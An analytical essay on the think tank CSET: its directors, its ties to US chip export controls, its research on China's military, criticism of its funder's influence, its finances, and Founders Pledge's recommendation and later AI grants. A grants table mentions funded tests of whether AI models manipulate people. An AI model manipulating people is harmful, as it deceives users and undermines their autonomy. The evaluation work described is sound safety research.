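Jason Matheny left CSET for the White House in March 2021, about a year or less after Founders Pledge had recommended the centre mainly because of his abilities. CSET broke the news on Twitter on 8 March, according to Nextgov's *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments* (2021). He took three posts at once, listed in CSET's *Former IARPA Head Lands Three New White House Tech Roles*: deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security, coordinator for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and deputy director for national security at the White House science office. He stayed until June 2022 and now runs the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organisation.

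CSET's founder, Matheny, left for the White House, which is a success of a sort for a think tank that prepares people for government. CSET can't claim much credit, though, because he had already run IARPA.

Head of data science Dewey Murdick took over, at first as interim director, according to CNAS's *Dr. Dewey Murdick*. He led CSET for about four and a half years, twice as long as Matheny. Helen Toner succeeded him on 2 September 2025, as CSET announced in *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). She was still interim director in April 2026, but by August CSET's *Helen Toner* listed her title without "interim".

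All three directors were on the founding team, which probably made the changes easier. CSET had more than 50 staff in August 2021, and Toner described a 50-person team in 2025, so it survived Matheny's departure but stopped growing. Open Philanthropy had warned that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left, but five months after he did, it made its largest grant to CSET since the founding one. In The Hoya's *CSET Receives $42 Million Grant, Set to Self-Fund Through 2025*, Murdick called the founding grant "basically a risk" and the new one "validation funding".

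Founders Pledge had based its recommendation on CSET's "organizational strength", especially Matheny's abilities. The organisation turned out to matter more than Matheny did. In September 2025, four and a half years after Matheny left, Founders Pledge still had the same text on its website.

### Chip export controls

The most important policy linked to CSET's people is the Biden administration's restriction on selling advanced AI chips to China. The link is Ben Buchanan, who directed CSET's Hewlett-funded CyberAI programme. Matheny hired him into the White House to help write AI policy, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects" of the attempt to restrict chip exports.

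Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a law that lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. CSET lent out at least one other person this way, research analyst Will Hunt, who went to advise the Commerce Department on policy. That department administers export controls, but CSET doesn't say what Hunt worked on.

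It's hard to say how much credit CSET deserves for the chip policy. It had published an early paper on why AI chips matter and put Buchanan and Matheny in the same small organisation, which presumably made the hire more likely. But Buchanan was also a Georgetown professor, and the university could probably have lent him out without CSET. An administration worried about China might also have restricted chips without either of them. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". By that account, CSET helped prepare an official who then made policy, which is half of its mission but a smaller achievement than designing the policy.

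US and allied controls seem to have slowed China. Hanna Dohmen, a CSET analyst, told CNBC in November 2025 that China's chip-making "still lags significantly" because of controls on manufacturing equipment, and CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reprints the remark. Slowing China may not make a catastrophe less likely, and the same doubt applied to CSET's early papers on competition. The controls could also push China to build its own supply chain, and one of CSET's public data tools already tracks China's progress in making chips.

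### Research on China's army, and testimony

CSET's contribution is much easier to isolate in its research on Chinese military purchasing. For a September 2025 report, its analysts reviewed nearly 3,000 AI-related contract awards to find out who supplies the People's Liberation Army. They found that the army was buying from newer vendors as well as its traditional state-owned contractors. CSET built the dataset itself, and had earlier used similar records to compare what the U.S. and Chinese militaries were buying in 2020.

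The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive on the report. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with China, gave the main speech at a CSET conference based partly on it, though someone in his position presumably needed little persuading. CSET says the report also informed congressional oversight of chip exports to China, but it makes this claim in an annual report that also thanks its donors, and it doesn't name a decision that changed.

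This work also shows how CSET could reinforce the preoccupation that Open Philanthropy had wanted it to correct. Cole McFaul and Sam Bresnick of CSET warned in Foreign Policy that, unless the US changed its policies, it might face a Chinese army that was better armed and better connected to civilian innovators. Accurate information about that army is useful to officials whatever their views, but it isn't obviously advice about accidents or arms races.

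A workshop CSET held in summer 2025 came closer to the founding grant's purpose. It covered the automation of AI research, meaning AI systems that do more and more of the work of building their successors. The experts disagreed strongly, so CSET described where they unexpectedly agreed and which data would help resolve their disagreements. Axios covered the resulting report in January 2026. CSET thought the subject was largely missing from policy debates at the time. If so, the workshop was a good use of a think tank's freedom to study issues before policymakers ask about them. CSET reports no effect on policy so far.

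Toner also testified to a House subcommittee in May 2025, where she made recommendations on the security and transparency of the most advanced US models. She testified to the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Testimony is easy to verify, but committees hear many witnesses, and most hearings don't change any laws. Toner might have been invited even without CSET, because she had been on the OpenAI board that briefly removed Sam Altman in 2023.

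CSET (2024) counted 93 publications, 20 events and 200 briefings for decision-makers that year. These figures are good evidence that CSET was busy and that officials were willing to meet its staff, but they don't show what the officials did differently afterwards.

### Criticism of the funder's influence

Some critics think CSET's people had too much influence. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to federal agencies about the AI specialists the Biden administration had borrowed under the personnel law. He saw "reasonable concerns" that they were shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He named Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Open Philanthropy's money with his wife, Cari Tuna.

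The Washington Examiner repeated the charge in April 2026. The suspicion is that people whose employer depended on Moskovitz's money wrote a policy that suited a company he partly owned. Moskovitz was a major investor in the AI company Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021, about when Matheny and Buchanan joined the administration. In 2025 Anthropic urged the new Trump administration to keep the chip controls. The Examiner put Open Philanthropy's support for CSET at $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost $5 million less than Open Philanthropy's figures.

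The evidence for a financial motive is thin. Anthropic wrote its letter in 2025, when the policy already existed, so the letter shows that the company liked the policy but not that it arranged it. The Examiner conceded that ties to CSET don't mean that donors dictated anyone's opinions, since donors often choose people who already agree with them. Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also asked Matheny for comment through RAND but printed none. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

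The small number of people involved is a better reason for concern. One funder, Open Philanthropy, launched CSET, paid for almost all of it and vouched for it to Founders Pledge, and two of CSET's senior staff then helped to make national policy in the same field. None of this is improper, and anyone who funds a think tank hopes that officials will listen to it. But if Open Philanthropy's view of AI was mistaken, hardly anyone involved was well placed to notice. The criticism is also awkward for CSET's supporters because the more independently Buchanan acted in the White House, the less of the chip policy they can credit to donations to CSET.

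CSET's written rules mostly concern its employees' outside interests. CSET's *Funding Policy* requires staff to tell their managers about outside ties that overlap with their work. CSET records these ties in an internal register that outsiders can't check. It reviews the register twice a year and whenever a project starts, and it can add a disclosure to a report or take someone off a project. CSET also says that policymakers' questions and its own staff's ideas determine its research agenda, and that it doesn't lobby. These rules make it harder for a donor to dictate a conclusion, but they do less to prevent the bias that could arise because every researcher knows who funds nearly all of CSET's work.

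### Money after the 2021 grants

The 2021 grants were due to last through 2025. By late 2024, CSET was asking the public for donations, writing that analysis of the quality it produces "requires sustainable funding".

Hewlett's support was shrinking by then. The Hewlett Foundation had given CyberAI $3 million over three years in March 2022. It gave CSET as a whole $300,000 over two years in December 2023, and a one-year grant of $275,000 followed in October 2024. While all three grants overlapped, they averaged $1.425 million a year. After the CyberAI grant ended in March 2025, the other two came to $425,000 a year, and both expired before 2026. In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation (2026) announced a five-year, $100 million programme on emerging technology and security, which is almost exactly CSET's subject. It named Stanford's Hoover Institution and a Vanderbilt institute among the first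 recipients but didn't mention CSET, though the list was incomplete and more grants were to follow.

Open Philanthropy's later support is difficult to trace. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, which draws on US tax filings, lists $17.89 million for CSET in 2023 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. This could be an instalment of the August 2021 grant or new money. Grantable also lists two Good Ventures grants to Georgetown in 2024, totalling $20.4 million, but not their purpose. Some of CSET's money went to other researchers through a multimillion-dollar programme of technical grants that Toner ran, so dividing CSET's income by its staff overstates what each employee cost.

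CSET does not appear to have run out of money at the end of 2025. It started 2026 with a new project, ATLAS, which uses language models to extract data from scientific papers. It also planned more work on the most advanced AI.

CSET's donor list, as of September 2026, groups donors by how much they have given. Open Philanthropy, still listed under its old name, is the only donor in the top band of $10 million or more. Six donors are in the $1 million to $10 million band: Hewlett, Google.org, the Musk Foundation, the NobleReach Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and an individual, Craig Falls. Hewlett's four known grants total $5.575 million. If the remaining donors each gave only the minimum for their band, CSET has received about $12.4 million from donors other than Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's share would then have fallen from 98% to about 89%, assuming it gave nothing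 new after 2021. Its share would be higher if it made new grants and lower if other donors gave more than the minimum.

The list also includes several technology companies, among them Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. Nvidia sells the kind of chips that the export controls were meant to keep out of China, so at least one donor's interests conflict with the policy that critics associate with CSET. Nvidia gave less than $15,000, as did Richard Danzig, whose warnings about technological superiority Open Philanthropy had endorsed in 2019.

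### How much the recommendation moved

Founders Pledge isn't on CSET's donor list. Its members could be listed under their own names or under either of the two entries marked "Anonymous", one for $15,000 to $199,999 and the other for $2,500 to $14,999. If each anonymous entry is one donor and members gave only through these entries, their gifts came to less than $215,000. Effective Giving, which also advises wealthy donors, is listed at $200,000 to $499,999. The list is incomplete, since it omits the Public Interest Technology University Network, which CSET thanked for its support in 2021.

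Founders Pledge's own records don't answer the question either. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* is marked as incomplete and gives no sums. The tax data in ProPublica's *Founders Pledge Inc* show that the US arm spent $4.9 million on charitable purposes in 2020 and $26.5 million in 2021. Those totals limit what CSET could have received through the US arm, but they cover every cause, and members can also give directly. The *2022 FP Impact Report* puts members' gifts to recommended charities that year at $26 million. Its featured example on existential risk is the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, which started with seed funding from Founders Pledge.

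There is no public figure for how much money CSET received because of the recommendation. The amount was probably small, since a large gift would have been worth advertising to other members, but this is a guess based on the lack of any such publicity.

### Founders Pledge's later AI giving

Some of Founders Pledge's AI money went into testing AI models. In 2023 its US arm gave $1,846,000 to the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, according to Intellispect's *Founders Pledge Inc*. Founders Pledge also runs a Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, whose researchers choose grants on behalf of its donors. The fund has supported work at CNAS, a Washington think tank much like CSET, on how the US government could prepare for catastrophic AI threats. Founders Pledge was therefore still interested in security think tanks, but the CNAS grants were for specific work on catastrophe, whereas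 it had recommended CSET as a whole.

In 2024 Founders Pledge published a 140-page report on advanced AI by Tom Barnes, who had spent part of that year advising the UK government. Barnes recommended that donors support four areas, and Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* named one organisation for each: the Centre for Long-Term Resilience for resilience to AI disasters, the Institute for Law and AI for government capacity, the Effective Institutions Project for coordination between the major players, and FAR AI for technical safety research.

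CSET would have fitted under government capacity, but Founders Pledge didn't mention it. The four were organisations Founders Pledge had "recently evaluated", and it hoped to add more, so it may not have looked at CSET again. Matheny's departure and the $46.92 million from Open Philanthropy would each have been a sensible reason to drop CSET, but Founders Pledge doesn't appear to have given either reason publicly.

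The fund's grants in early 2026 were small and specific. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five, worth $1,164,600 in total, of which members and other supporters gave $200,000 directly:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FAR.AI | $500,000 | Tests of whether AI models manipulate people, for the EU's AI Office |
| Future Matters | $301,600 | Coordination among about 130 organisations working on AI and biosecurity |
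| Apart Research | $200,000 | A six-month task force on manipulation tests, also for the AI Office |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | $100,000 | Polling and press work to protect the UK's AI safety institutions |
| EvalEval Coalition | $63,000 | A public dashboard for comparing test results across models |

Founders Pledge explained what each grant would pay for and, in most cases, why the money was needed soon. For example, the AI Office would gain the power on 2 August 2026 to enforce rules on advanced AI, but lacked the staff to develop the tests itself. The recommendation of CSET included no comparable explanation. The money also goes further in small groups. At roughly $314,000 per person a year, CSET could have employed one person for about two and a half months with the $63,000 for EvalEval's dashboard.

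In May 2026, Founders Pledge's website still listed CSET as one of five recommendations in the summary of its *Safeguarding the future report*. According to a notice there, the last update was in 2019 and Founders Pledge's overall views "remain unchanged". The date must be wrong, because Founders Pledge only added CSET in 2020. A member who found the page could easily have taken CSET for a current recommendation.
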